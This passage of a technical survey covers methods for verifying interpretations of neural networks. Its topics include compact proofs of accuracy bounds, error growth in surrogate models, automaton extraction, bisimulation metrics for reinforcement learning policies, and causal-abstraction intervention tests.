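The second strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, it must also be right on lists that mix them. For the list 3, 17, 50, 8, it is enough to check lists such as 3, 3, 50, 8 and 17, 17, 50, 8, which have the same maximum and last number and at most one other value. The program also computes in advance how much attention each number receives and how it affects the output. The proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

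Going from triples to pairs shortens the proof only 16-fold and lowers the proved accuracy by another 25 points. The program can no longer consider all three numbers together, so it must take the worst case for one of them separately. Regrouping the terms reduces this loss. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y is between 0 and 1. The sum is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −1, because y takes a different value in each. Moving the parts that depend on y into the same term before taking the minimum removes this error. In the networks, this doubled the proved accuracy. A few other strategies of about the same length, which bounded one minor part of the network more crudely, proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

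The short proofs also treat the table of attention scores as if its only component were the one that favours large numbers. On average, that component is about 620 times stronger than the next. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks where this component dominated more, which supports using the bound to measure how faithful an explanation is. But the relationship was loose. Even for the strategy with the clearest trend, dominance accounted for only 41% of the variation in tightness.

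### Why small errors add up

A mechanistic explanation leaves out many small terms that seem to have no purpose. These mostly cancel when the network runs, but a proof has to allow for the case where they don't, unless that case can be shown to be impossible. For example, if an output includes 100 leftover terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01 with random sign, their total is usually between −0.2 and 0.2, but it could reach 1 or −1. When one such step feeds into the next, the worst cases multiply.

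Gross and colleagues found this problem in a single attention head. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and keeping only the main component of that product causes little error. Keeping only the main component of each matrix would take less computation, but the worst-case error is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the bound on accuracy useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

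One remedy is to fine-tune the network to suppress the noise. In Daniel Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross described projects that do this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list one of them, a paper by Jaburi and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, as forthcoming. A proof obtained this way applies to the fine-tuned network, so a conclusion about the original would still need a bound on the difference between the two. Gross also pointed out that fine-tuning cannot remove all the noise, since some of it comes from circuits that the network needs for other purposes.

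### Comparing rival explanations

Compact proofs can also help to choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) revisited a task for which two research teams had published explanations that seemed to contradict each other. The network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and must name the reordering that results from doing one after the other. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and showed that the two earlier explanations describe different properties of the same neurons.

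Their proof uses a surrogate, an idealised network that the program builds to follow the explanation exactly. The program computes the margin by which the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Under the margin rule, the proved accuracy is the share of the 14,400 input pairs where the margin is larger than the possible error. The idealised network's symmetry makes its margin the same for every pair, so the program needs to run it only once.

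On 100 trained networks, all with a true accuracy of about 100%, the proved lower bound on accuracy averaged 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found 45 that departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires. For the other 55, the bound averaged 91.7%. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair.

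A proof based on one of the earlier explanations, in which neurons respond equally to whole families of reorderings, gave a bound of 0% for every network. This is limited evidence against the explanation, which is partly right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof. Although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a useless bound may only mean that nobody has found the right proof. Wu and colleagues also note that the causal tests used to support the earlier explanation gave similar results on a network where it could not hold.

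### Larger models

People have to write these proofs by hand for each task, which would be impractical for a large model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could construct them from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that represents the activations of many layers with one list of features. If εₗ is a bound on the gap between the real and the reconstructed activations at layer l, then

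εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ.

Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the gap between the layer's output on the reconstructed activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction for the next layer. As in Prabhakar's bound for merged networks, errors can multiply from layer to layer. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the bound was informative for single feed-forward layers but useless for the whole model.

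Part of tₗ arises because several features feed into the same neuron and their effects do not add linearly. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's fidelity at that layer, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes a useful bound for larger models more likely, but the researchers did not obtain one.

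Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work at a larger scale by verifying one layer at a time. For GPT-2 and other language models, they bound the gap between a layer and the sparse component used to interpret it. Each bound holds for a set of activations around those of a given sentence and its paraphrases. To cover the whole model, they would have to show that everything one layer can produce from its set lies inside the set assumed for the next, which they have not achieved. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed set was about five times too small, even after they retrained the sparse component to make it easier to verify.

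Hadad and colleagues' guarantees hold only near particular images, while Gross and colleagues' bounds cover every possible list. But a proved accuracy of 95%, like a fidelity score, doesn't rule out failures on the inputs that matter most. When Filan raised this objection, Gross replied that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases and bound each one, so one can give more weight to the cases that matter, though the resulting bound may be much worse. An accuracy bound also doesn't show how the network works, since brute force gives the best bound without any explanation. The evidence for a mechanism is how much the explanation shortens the proof.

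Researchers disagree about whether such proofs will ever work for large models. Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on Max-of-K, calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, and sees the work as a step towards alternatives. The results so far fit ARC's view better, because worst-case errors already ruined some bounds within a single attention head. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate the typical effect of noise instead of its worst case. That approach would probably extend to larger networks, but it would give an estimate of the network's accuracy instead of a guarantee.

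## Surrogates for systems that act over time

Many networks run in a loop, where each step depends on the one before. A recurrent network processes text one symbol at a time and updates its internal state after each symbol, and a network that steers a vehicle changes the position from which it steers next. If a surrogate for such a system makes a small error at one step, it starts the next step from the wrong state. Errors don't carry over this way when a network handles each input separately.

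### How errors grow

Suppose one step takes the original from state s to F(s) and the surrogate from s to G(s), and these results are never more than ε apart. Suppose also that F stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most λ. If the original is in state s and the surrogate has drifted to s′, their distance after one more step is

|F(s) − G(s′)| ≤ |F(s) − F(s′)| + |F(s′) − G(s′)| ≤ λ|s − s′| + ε.

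If both start from the same state, the gap after n steps is therefore at most

ε(1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = ε(λⁿ − 1)/(λ − 1),

or nε when λ is 1. With ε = 0.01, this gives:

| λ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | just under 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When λ is below 1, old errors shrink and the gap never exceeds ε/(1 − λ). When λ is above 1, the earliest errors grow the most. For example, a surrogate that computes 1.1s + 0.01 instead of 1.1s is 11.6 away from the correct state after 50 steps, though errors that vary in sign would partly cancel.

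The derivation requires ε to hold at s′, a state that the surrogate has reached but the original may never visit, so testing the surrogate only on states from the original's runs is not enough. If we split the distance the other way, ε only has to hold on the original's states, but λ then has to limit how much the surrogate amplifies differences. No finite λ works for a decision tree, because its output jumps at every split, however small the change in the input.

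### Comparing networks that run continuously

In some recurrent networks, the activations change continuously. A network with one neuron might follow the equation

dy/dt = −y + wσ(y) + I,

where σ is the sigmoid, w is the weight of the neuron's connection to itself and I is a constant input. Donnarumma, Murano and Prevete (2015), in *Dynamic network functional comparison via approximate-bisimulation*, compared pairs of such networks without estimating λ. They searched for a function V(y₁, y₂) that is at least as large as the distance between the two networks' activations and never increases while both networks run. The largest value of V at the start then bounds the gap at every later time.

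The search requires polynomial equations, so they replaced the sigmoid with a degree-eight polynomial, whose mean error was 0.063. They then compared a neuron with w = −15 to neurons with weights from −16 to −20. When both neurons started from the same activation, the bound on the gap between them rose from 0.20 to 0.92 as the weights moved apart. Simulations stayed within these bounds, but the proofs cover only the polynomial versions. With a weight of −15, an error of 0.063 in the sigmoid shifts the neuron's rate of change by 0.95, so a proved bound for the original neurons could be several times larger than 0.20.

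The bounds were much looser for neurons that can settle at more than one level. For weights of 6 and 7 with I = −2.5, the bound on the gap between their activations was 22.8, although the equations keep both activations between −2.5 and 4.5, so the gap cannot exceed 7. The method also scaled poorly. When Donnarumma and colleagues added a constant input of 0.1 to one of two otherwise identical networks, the average bound was 0.19 for two-neuron networks and 13 for three-neuron networks.

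### Learning an automaton from queries

If a recurrent network accepts or rejects strings of symbols, a finite automaton with few enough states to draw on a page may be able to give the same answers. The usual way to extract one is L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be done by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network. If it doesn't, the query must return a counterexample, a string on which the two differ.

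L* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that separates them, meaning that the network accepts one string and rejects the other when the continuation is added to both. Suppose a network accepts every string with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so these lead to different states. The string "11" gets the same answers as the empty string for every continuation tried, so it leads back to the first state. Once every state has a next state for each symbol, L* proposes an automaton. Each counterexample to the proposal provides a new continuation that separates two strings L* had wrongly assigned to the same state. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that if some finite automaton gives the same answers as the network and every query is answered correctly, L* finds the smallest such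 automaton in polynomially many steps.

Running the network cannot answer an equivalence query, because there are infinitely many strings to check. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) therefore compared the automaton from L* with a second one, which they built by dividing the network's internal states into regions. When the two automata disagreed about a string, Weiss et al. ran the network on it. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, they divided the regions further. They stopped when the two automata agreed, which does not prove that either one matches the network.

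In 36 of 54 experiments with small random languages, the extracted automaton recognised exactly the language the network was trained on. In one other experiment, the procedure stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the procedure found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. However, the procedure did not produce a usable surrogate in 400 seconds. The last automaton L* proposed had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The counterexamples are still reliable evidence of how the network behaves, because Weiss and colleagues ran the network on each of them.

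### What random tests guarantee

Angluin also proposed answering equivalence queries by random sampling, and Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine applied this idea to neural networks in 2018. This gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α, the final automaton disagrees with the network on at most a fraction q of strings drawn from the distribution used for testing.

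L* may propose many automata, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck, so later tests need larger samples. For the i-th test, da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use

n = (ln(1/α) + i ln 2)/q

samples. An automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction q passes this test with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ e^(−qn) = α/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to at most α over all tests. With α = 0.05 and q = 0.001, the tenth test needs about 9,900 strings, compared with about 3,000 for an auditor who tests only one surrogate.

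The guarantee can hold for a useless automaton. Very few random strings are email addresses, so an automaton that rejects everything would probably pass the test for the email network. Weiss and colleagues saw a similar problem with two networks trained on balanced parentheses. The automata extracted with random sampling handled parentheses nested at most two or three deep, while those extracted by comparing two automata handled nesting up to eight deep.

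The choice of strings can also hide what a network does. Da Silva and Yovine studied a transformer trained to accept strings of balanced brackets. They first used a learner that runs the network only on balanced strings and assumes that it rejects all others. The extracted grammar was exactly the grammar of balanced brackets, but a network that accepted every string would have produced the same grammar. When they let the learner run the network on unbalanced strings too, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 (79%). These strings came up during learning and are not a random sample, so this percentage does not estimate the network's error rate on unbalanced strings.

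### Transformers and exact comparison

A transformer has no single state that it updates after each symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore imitates the transformer with an intermediate model that has such a state, and extracts the automaton from that model. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) argues that the automaton's states then correspond to those of the intermediate model, not the transformer, and extracts automata from the transformer directly.

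The objection matters less if the conclusion concerns only outputs. Rates of disagreement add across successive surrogates, as error bounds do, so if the rates for two successive steps are 1% and 2%, the automaton and the transformer disagree at most 3% of the time.

An automaton can also match a network exactly without being simpler or more informative to read. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that every encoder–decoder transformer with finite-precision numbers, excluding its final softmax, has an automaton that matches it bit for bit. Each state of this automaton stores every bit of an activation vector, so a vector of 512 16-bit numbers requires at least 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

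For recurrent networks, no program can decide in every case whether a given automaton matches the network exactly. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves this for networks that assign probabilities to strings and use the ReLU activation function, max(0, h). The proof turns any computer program into a network, so that whether the network matches a certain one-state automaton depends on whether the program halts, which no method can decide for all programs. No program can compute a distance between automata and such networks either, because the distance would be zero exactly when they match.

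The proof depends on strings of any length and numbers of unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has finitely many states, so an exact comparison is possible in principle, but there are usually far too many states to check.

### A distance between states

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy learns to choose actions in an environment. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. In each state, the policy chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state that may be random. The value V(s) of a state is the expected total of the rewards from there on,

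r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count less.

A bisimulation metric measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. For a fixed policy, it is the function d that satisfies

d(s, t) = (1 − γ)|r(s) − r(t)| + γW(s, t).

Here r(s) is the expected reward in state s, and W(s, t) is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states from s and t. This is the smallest average distance within pairs, over all ways of pairing the next states of s with those of t that respect their probabilities. The distance within each pair is also measured by d, so the definition refers to itself, but only one function satisfies it because γ is below 1. The distance d(s, t) is zero exactly when s and t are bisimilar.

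The metric limits how much the values of two states can differ:

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t)/(1 − γ).

The proof is by induction on the length of the run. If the inequality holds for the next states, their values differ by at most W/(1 − γ) on average, and the discount multiplies this by γ. Adding the difference in immediate rewards, |r(s) − r(t)|, gives d(s, t)/(1 − γ).

The division by 1 − γ can turn a small distance into a large difference in value. For example, suppose two states each lead only back to themselves, with rewards of 0.50 and 0.49 per step. The distance between them is 0.01, but with γ = 0.99 their values are 50 and 49.

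### Distilling a policy with an abstract model

Computing this metric is impractical when states are continuous and the environment's probabilities are unknown. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, estimate a bound from samples instead. They run a trained policy and use the recorded steps to train an abstraction map from the environment's states to a finite set of abstract states. At the same time, they train both a model of how abstract states follow one another and a distilled policy whose only input is the abstract state. Standard software can then calculate how likely the distilled policy is to fail in the abstract model.

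To apply this result to the real environment, they need to know how well the abstract model predicts it. At each step, they consider the probabilities that the environment and the model give to any set of abstract next states, and take the largest difference. The transition loss L is the average of this difference over the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment. For the discounted probability of reaching a failure, the average gap between the environment and the model is at most

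γL/(1 − γ).

Since the true probabilities are unknown, Delgrange and colleagues average 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the abstract state that came next. With their experimental settings, about 33,400 steps are enough for this average to be within 0.01 of its true value with 99.5% confidence. The true value is never below L, but it can be well above L. For example, if the next state depends on a fair coin toss and the model correctly gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, then L is 0 but the average of 1 − p is 0.5.

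They tested the method on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, and the estimates of L were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) introduced a version that distils policies up to ten times faster. The table gives the faster version's results for γ = 0.99, with the bound calculated from the formula above.

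| Task | Abstract states | Upper estimate of L | Discounted failure probability in the model | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds supports a conclusion about failures in the real environment. A bound of 0.1 would require L to be about 0.001. The true gaps may be small, because the estimates overstate L and the formula assumes errors never cancel, but the guarantee does not prove that they are.

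Even a tight bound would apply only to the distilled policy, not to the network it imitates. Delgrange and colleagues report that the distilled policy sometimes outperformed the original, so the two do not always behave alike. Transferring a safety result to the original network would also require a bound on the effect of every action on which the two differ.

### Using the surrogate instead of the network

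That last step is unnecessary if the surrogate replaces the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) do this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained policy. They verify the tree and then use it as the controller.

A decision tree trained only on the network's runs would have no examples of what to do in states the tree reaches through its own mistakes. VIPER therefore repeatedly runs the current tree, records the action the network would choose in every state the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward.

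The weighting matters because agreement with the network can be a poor guide to performance. Bastani and colleagues construct a task where the best total reward is T, the number of steps allowed. One policy differs from the best one in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every state and earns less than 1 below the best total. If each mistake can forfeit all later reward, the bound on lost reward for the earlier method that VIPER builds on grows as T². With the weighting, the bound grows only as T, provided the surrogate is accurate in the states that matter most. The proof does not cover decision trees, for which VIPER uses a heuristic.

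In one experiment, a network learned a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network and a tree with 31 nodes both played perfectly in 50 test games of 250 steps. But a verifier found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle can move back and forth and miss it. After the researchers added a node to the tree, the verifier proved that the tree never loses from the allowed starting positions. Each verification took less than five seconds.

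The network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it made others. The tree's counterexample therefore did not apply to the network, and the later proof for the tree did not show that the network was safe.

Even when a tree replaces the network, a safety proof holds only if the verifier's model of the environment is correct. The researchers knew the exact rules of the simplified Pong, but for balancing a pole on a cart they used a linear approximation of the physics and proved safety only for the first ten steps. They had no model of the original Atari game, so they could check only whether small changes to a state would alter the tree's action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A verifier for neural networks, applied to a network trained for the same game, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed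 out after an hour on the fifth.

The tree for the Atari game had 769 nodes. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned about 4% less reward than the network it imitated. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people cannot work through trees this deep, even though a program can list the rules behind any action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so smaller trees may sometimes perform as well.

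The bank could also replace the network with the auditor's tree for lending decisions. The tree's accuracy would then matter more than its fidelity to the network, and anyone could check a decision by reading the branch that produced it. But this would not help an applicant whom the network has already refused, because explaining the refusal still requires a conclusion about the network.

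## Testing whether internal steps correspond

The claim "the network relies on time in the job" is about the network's internal steps, so even an exact match between a surrogate's outputs and the network's cannot establish it. To test such claims, researchers change activations inside the network and check whether the output changes as the surrogate predicts. The surrogate is usually a short algorithm proposed as a description of how the network solves a task. These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* sets out in general form.

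### Intervening on both models

An abstraction map τ sends each state of the network to a state of the algorithm, typically by assigning a separate group of neurons to each of the algorithm's variables. An intervention i fixes some of the network's activations, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, which fixes some of its variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

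τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

for every intervention i under consideration. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three digits x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location L in its hidden layers, then adds z. To test this, we use a procedure called an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 6), then copy the activations at L from the source run into the base run and let the network finish. If L holds x + y, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

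One such test proves little, because a network that holds y + z at L can also pass it. In this example, its output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With the source 4, 5, 9, the output would be 12 if L holds x + y and 15 if it holds y + z. For random digits, a network that holds y + z at L would pass the test for x + y 6.7% of the time. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, a million in this case, and require the same for the location that holds z.

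Larger tasks have too many pairs to try, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (interventions tried).

If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is label agreement. IIA is a fidelity score averaged over interventions, so it can be high even when the algorithm fails on a group of inputs. Researchers can use it to compare hypotheses. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) does this for the language model GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers. At each layer, it measures how well the activations fit algorithms that add different pairs of the numbers first.

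The variable does not have to correspond to particular neurons. A network may store two values along directions that are not aligned with individual neurons, so that every neuron's activation depends on both. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations and intervenes on the rotated coordinates.

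### Bisimulation with interventions added

Let F be one step of the network and G the matching step of the algorithm. Without interventions, causal abstraction requires

τ(F(s)) = G(τ(s))

for every state s that some input produces. This is the matching step of a bisimulation between deterministic systems, with τ supplying the pairs. Interventions extend the requirement to states that no input produces, such as a layer in which some neurons have their values from one input and the rest from another.

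The mixed states make the test stronger. If we copy a whole layer from the source run, the network outputs its answer for the source, so the test can fail only if the two models already disagree on outputs. Copying only part of a layer can reveal differences between models whose outputs agree. The earlier networks A and B both output 1 exactly when their two inputs differ, and a bisimulation pairs their hidden states. A outputs its first hidden value minus twice its second, so copying the second value from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) makes A output −2. No such exchange can make B's output negative, because B adds two hidden values that are never below zero.

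### Four checks on an interpretation

IIA compares only final outputs, even though the interventions are internal. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also compare the internal states. They divide the network into components and write the interpretation as a program with one step per component. For each step, a function α translates the network's activations into the symbols the program uses, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. An interpretation has to satisfy four axioms at every step i:

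| Axiom | Procedure | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the program's first i steps | The network's translated state after component i |
| Component equivalence | Run only step i, starting from the network's translated state | The network's translated state after component i |
| Prefix replaceability | Run the program's first i steps, translate back, and let the network finish | The network's usual output |
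| Component replaceability | Replace only component i with the program's step | The network's usual output |

An axiom holds with error ε if the match fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs from a stated distribution. To estimate ε, Palumbo and colleagues count failures on test inputs and report the upper end of a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. With no failures on 80,000 inputs, this bound is 0.0000374.

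The main example is a small transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula of ten clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", with up to five true-or-false variables. The network has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. It is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

In Palumbo and colleagues' interpretation, the network's first block parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 of the 512 hidden neurons evaluate the formula, each responding to whether the formula is true under certain of the 32 possible assignments. The last step answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. The researchers fitted a small decision tree to each neuron's activity to describe what it responds to, so their interpretation of this one network contains 34 surrogate models, one per neuron.

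| Axiom | ε, parsing | ε, evaluating | ε, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.00433 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 |

The parsing step matched the network's state on every test formula. But replacing the real activations with typical ones for the same clauses changed the output on about 4% of formulas, so the real activations must carry information that the list of clauses omits and that sometimes affects the answer. The perfect match also depends on treating "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause; if order counts, ε is 0.849.

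The evaluating step has the largest error, partly because a mismatch at any of the 34 neurons counts as a failure. Most of these mismatches don't change the answer, since one active neuron is enough for "satisfiable".

Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description of the neurons, which lists the assignments that activate each one and allows no exceptions. It predicted the neurons' activity less well, with an ε of 0.309 versus 0.182, but it predicted the network's output better, with an ε of 0.0029 versus 0.0128. Someone who chose between the two descriptions by output fidelity would pick the one less faithful to the internal steps.

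The results also depend on γ, which translates the program's state back into activations. A neuron counts as active above 0.5, but γ sets active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, replacing the first two steps changes the output on up to 25% of formulas. In ordinary runs, the network may need several moderately active neurons to output "satisfiable", which would make the "any neuron" rule a simplification.

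The second example is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network represents each number a by the sines and cosines of wa for five frequencies w. It then uses trigonometric identities to compute the sine and cosine of w(a + b), and outputs the c that maximizes the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. Their evidence resembled the two component checks. Palumbo and colleagues added the prefix checks and report an ε of 0.000335, the value given by a perfect match on about 8,900 test inputs.

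However, sines and cosines vary continuously, so researchers have to decide how close two states must be to count as equal. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues counted states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε rose to 1 for both equivalence axioms. The perfect match is therefore good evidence about how the second step affects the output, but weak evidence about the values it computes.

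### Why checking each step is not enough

Suppose every step of a program matches the network on all but 2% of inputs, provided it starts from the network's own state. The program is in the right state after step i + 1 if it was in the right state after step i and step i + 1 made no error. In the worst case, every step fails on different inputs and the failure rates add up:

agreement after n steps ≥ 1 − nε.

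With ε = 0.02, the bound guarantees only 52% agreement after 24 steps and nothing after 50. If errors at different steps were independent, the guarantee would be 0.98ⁿ after n steps, or 62% after 24 and 36% after 50. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues can derive such a bound only if every component of the network is invertible and γ exactly reverses α. Real networks rarely meet these conditions, because a layer that sets negative numbers to zero discards information and so cannot be inverted.

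To test whether the checks detect accumulated errors, they damaged their own 2-SAT interpretation. They replaced each clause from the parsing step with a random one with 1% probability, which corrupts the clause list for almost 10% of formulas. The results of the component checks on the two later steps did not change, because these checks start from the network's own undamaged state. The prefix equivalence error rose from 0.182 to 0.212 at the evaluating step and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 at the last step.

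Errors can also disappear in later steps. In the undamaged interpretation, adding the three component errors gives a bound of 0.186 on the whole program's error, but the measured error was at most 0.0128. The prefix checks measure the accumulated error directly and need no more data than the component checks.

If a network computes the same thing twice, replacing one component at a time can hide a mistake, because the intact copy keeps the output correct. Palumbo and colleagues point out that detecting such a mistake requires replacing several components together. They give a preliminary axiom for such replacements but no efficient way to check it.

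### Interventions that act through unused pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that an intervention can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. They illustrate this with a toy network whose hidden values are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect it but is always zero.

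Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores x in the direction along which h₁ and h₂ rise together. Patching that direction sets h₁ + h₂ to its value in the source run and splits the change equally between them. With x = 1 in the base run and x = 5 in the source run, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts. But the change in output comes entirely from h₂, which has no effect on the output in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. To detect it, they remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the next layer, patch only the rest, and see whether the effect becomes much smaller.

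Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects h₃, the one value that really carries x. The part of h₃'s direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, while patching h₃ itself moves it to 5.

This counterexample works only if the remaining direction keeps its reduced length. Wu, Geiger and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. This weakens their point, although they expect it to strengthen it. The patch then changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so h₃ passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because in a network with a single output, removing the ineffective part leaves the same direction in both cases. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test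 works.

Their criticisms of the evidence from language models are stronger. In one task, GPT-2 is given a text in which Mary and John visit a shop, and has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that stores which name came first. In the feed-forward layers, where they reported illusions, the directions reached an IIA of at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. The patches there almost never produced the predicted answer, so few successes could have been illusory.

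Makelov and colleagues used a different score, the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name. A patch that lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025 scores about 50% without changing the answer. In a second task, recalling facts, they fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only reproduce the source's answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues recommend fitting directions on many examples and testing them on others. In their own experiments on the first task, a direction in the main stream of activations between layers reached an IIA of about 70%.

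Makelov and colleagues accept patching but want additional evidence that the patched direction is the one the network uses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues regard the unused pathways as facts about the network, not illusions. Their view is reasonable for studying how the network responds to interventions. A conclusion about how it handles ordinary inputs also requires checking that the components carrying the effect vary in ordinary runs, as h₃ does and h₂ does not.

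### Maps that do the computation themselves

Another objection is that a test can succeed because of computation done by the abstraction map rather than by the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, some map aligns any network with any algorithm. The proof requires fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations and carry out the algorithm itself.

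Their experiments show that this happens in practice. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, they reached an IIA of 100% for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task, comparing two pairs of objects, they reached over 80% for random networks. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach 100% on the name task, so the complexity of the map gives some information about what a network has learned.

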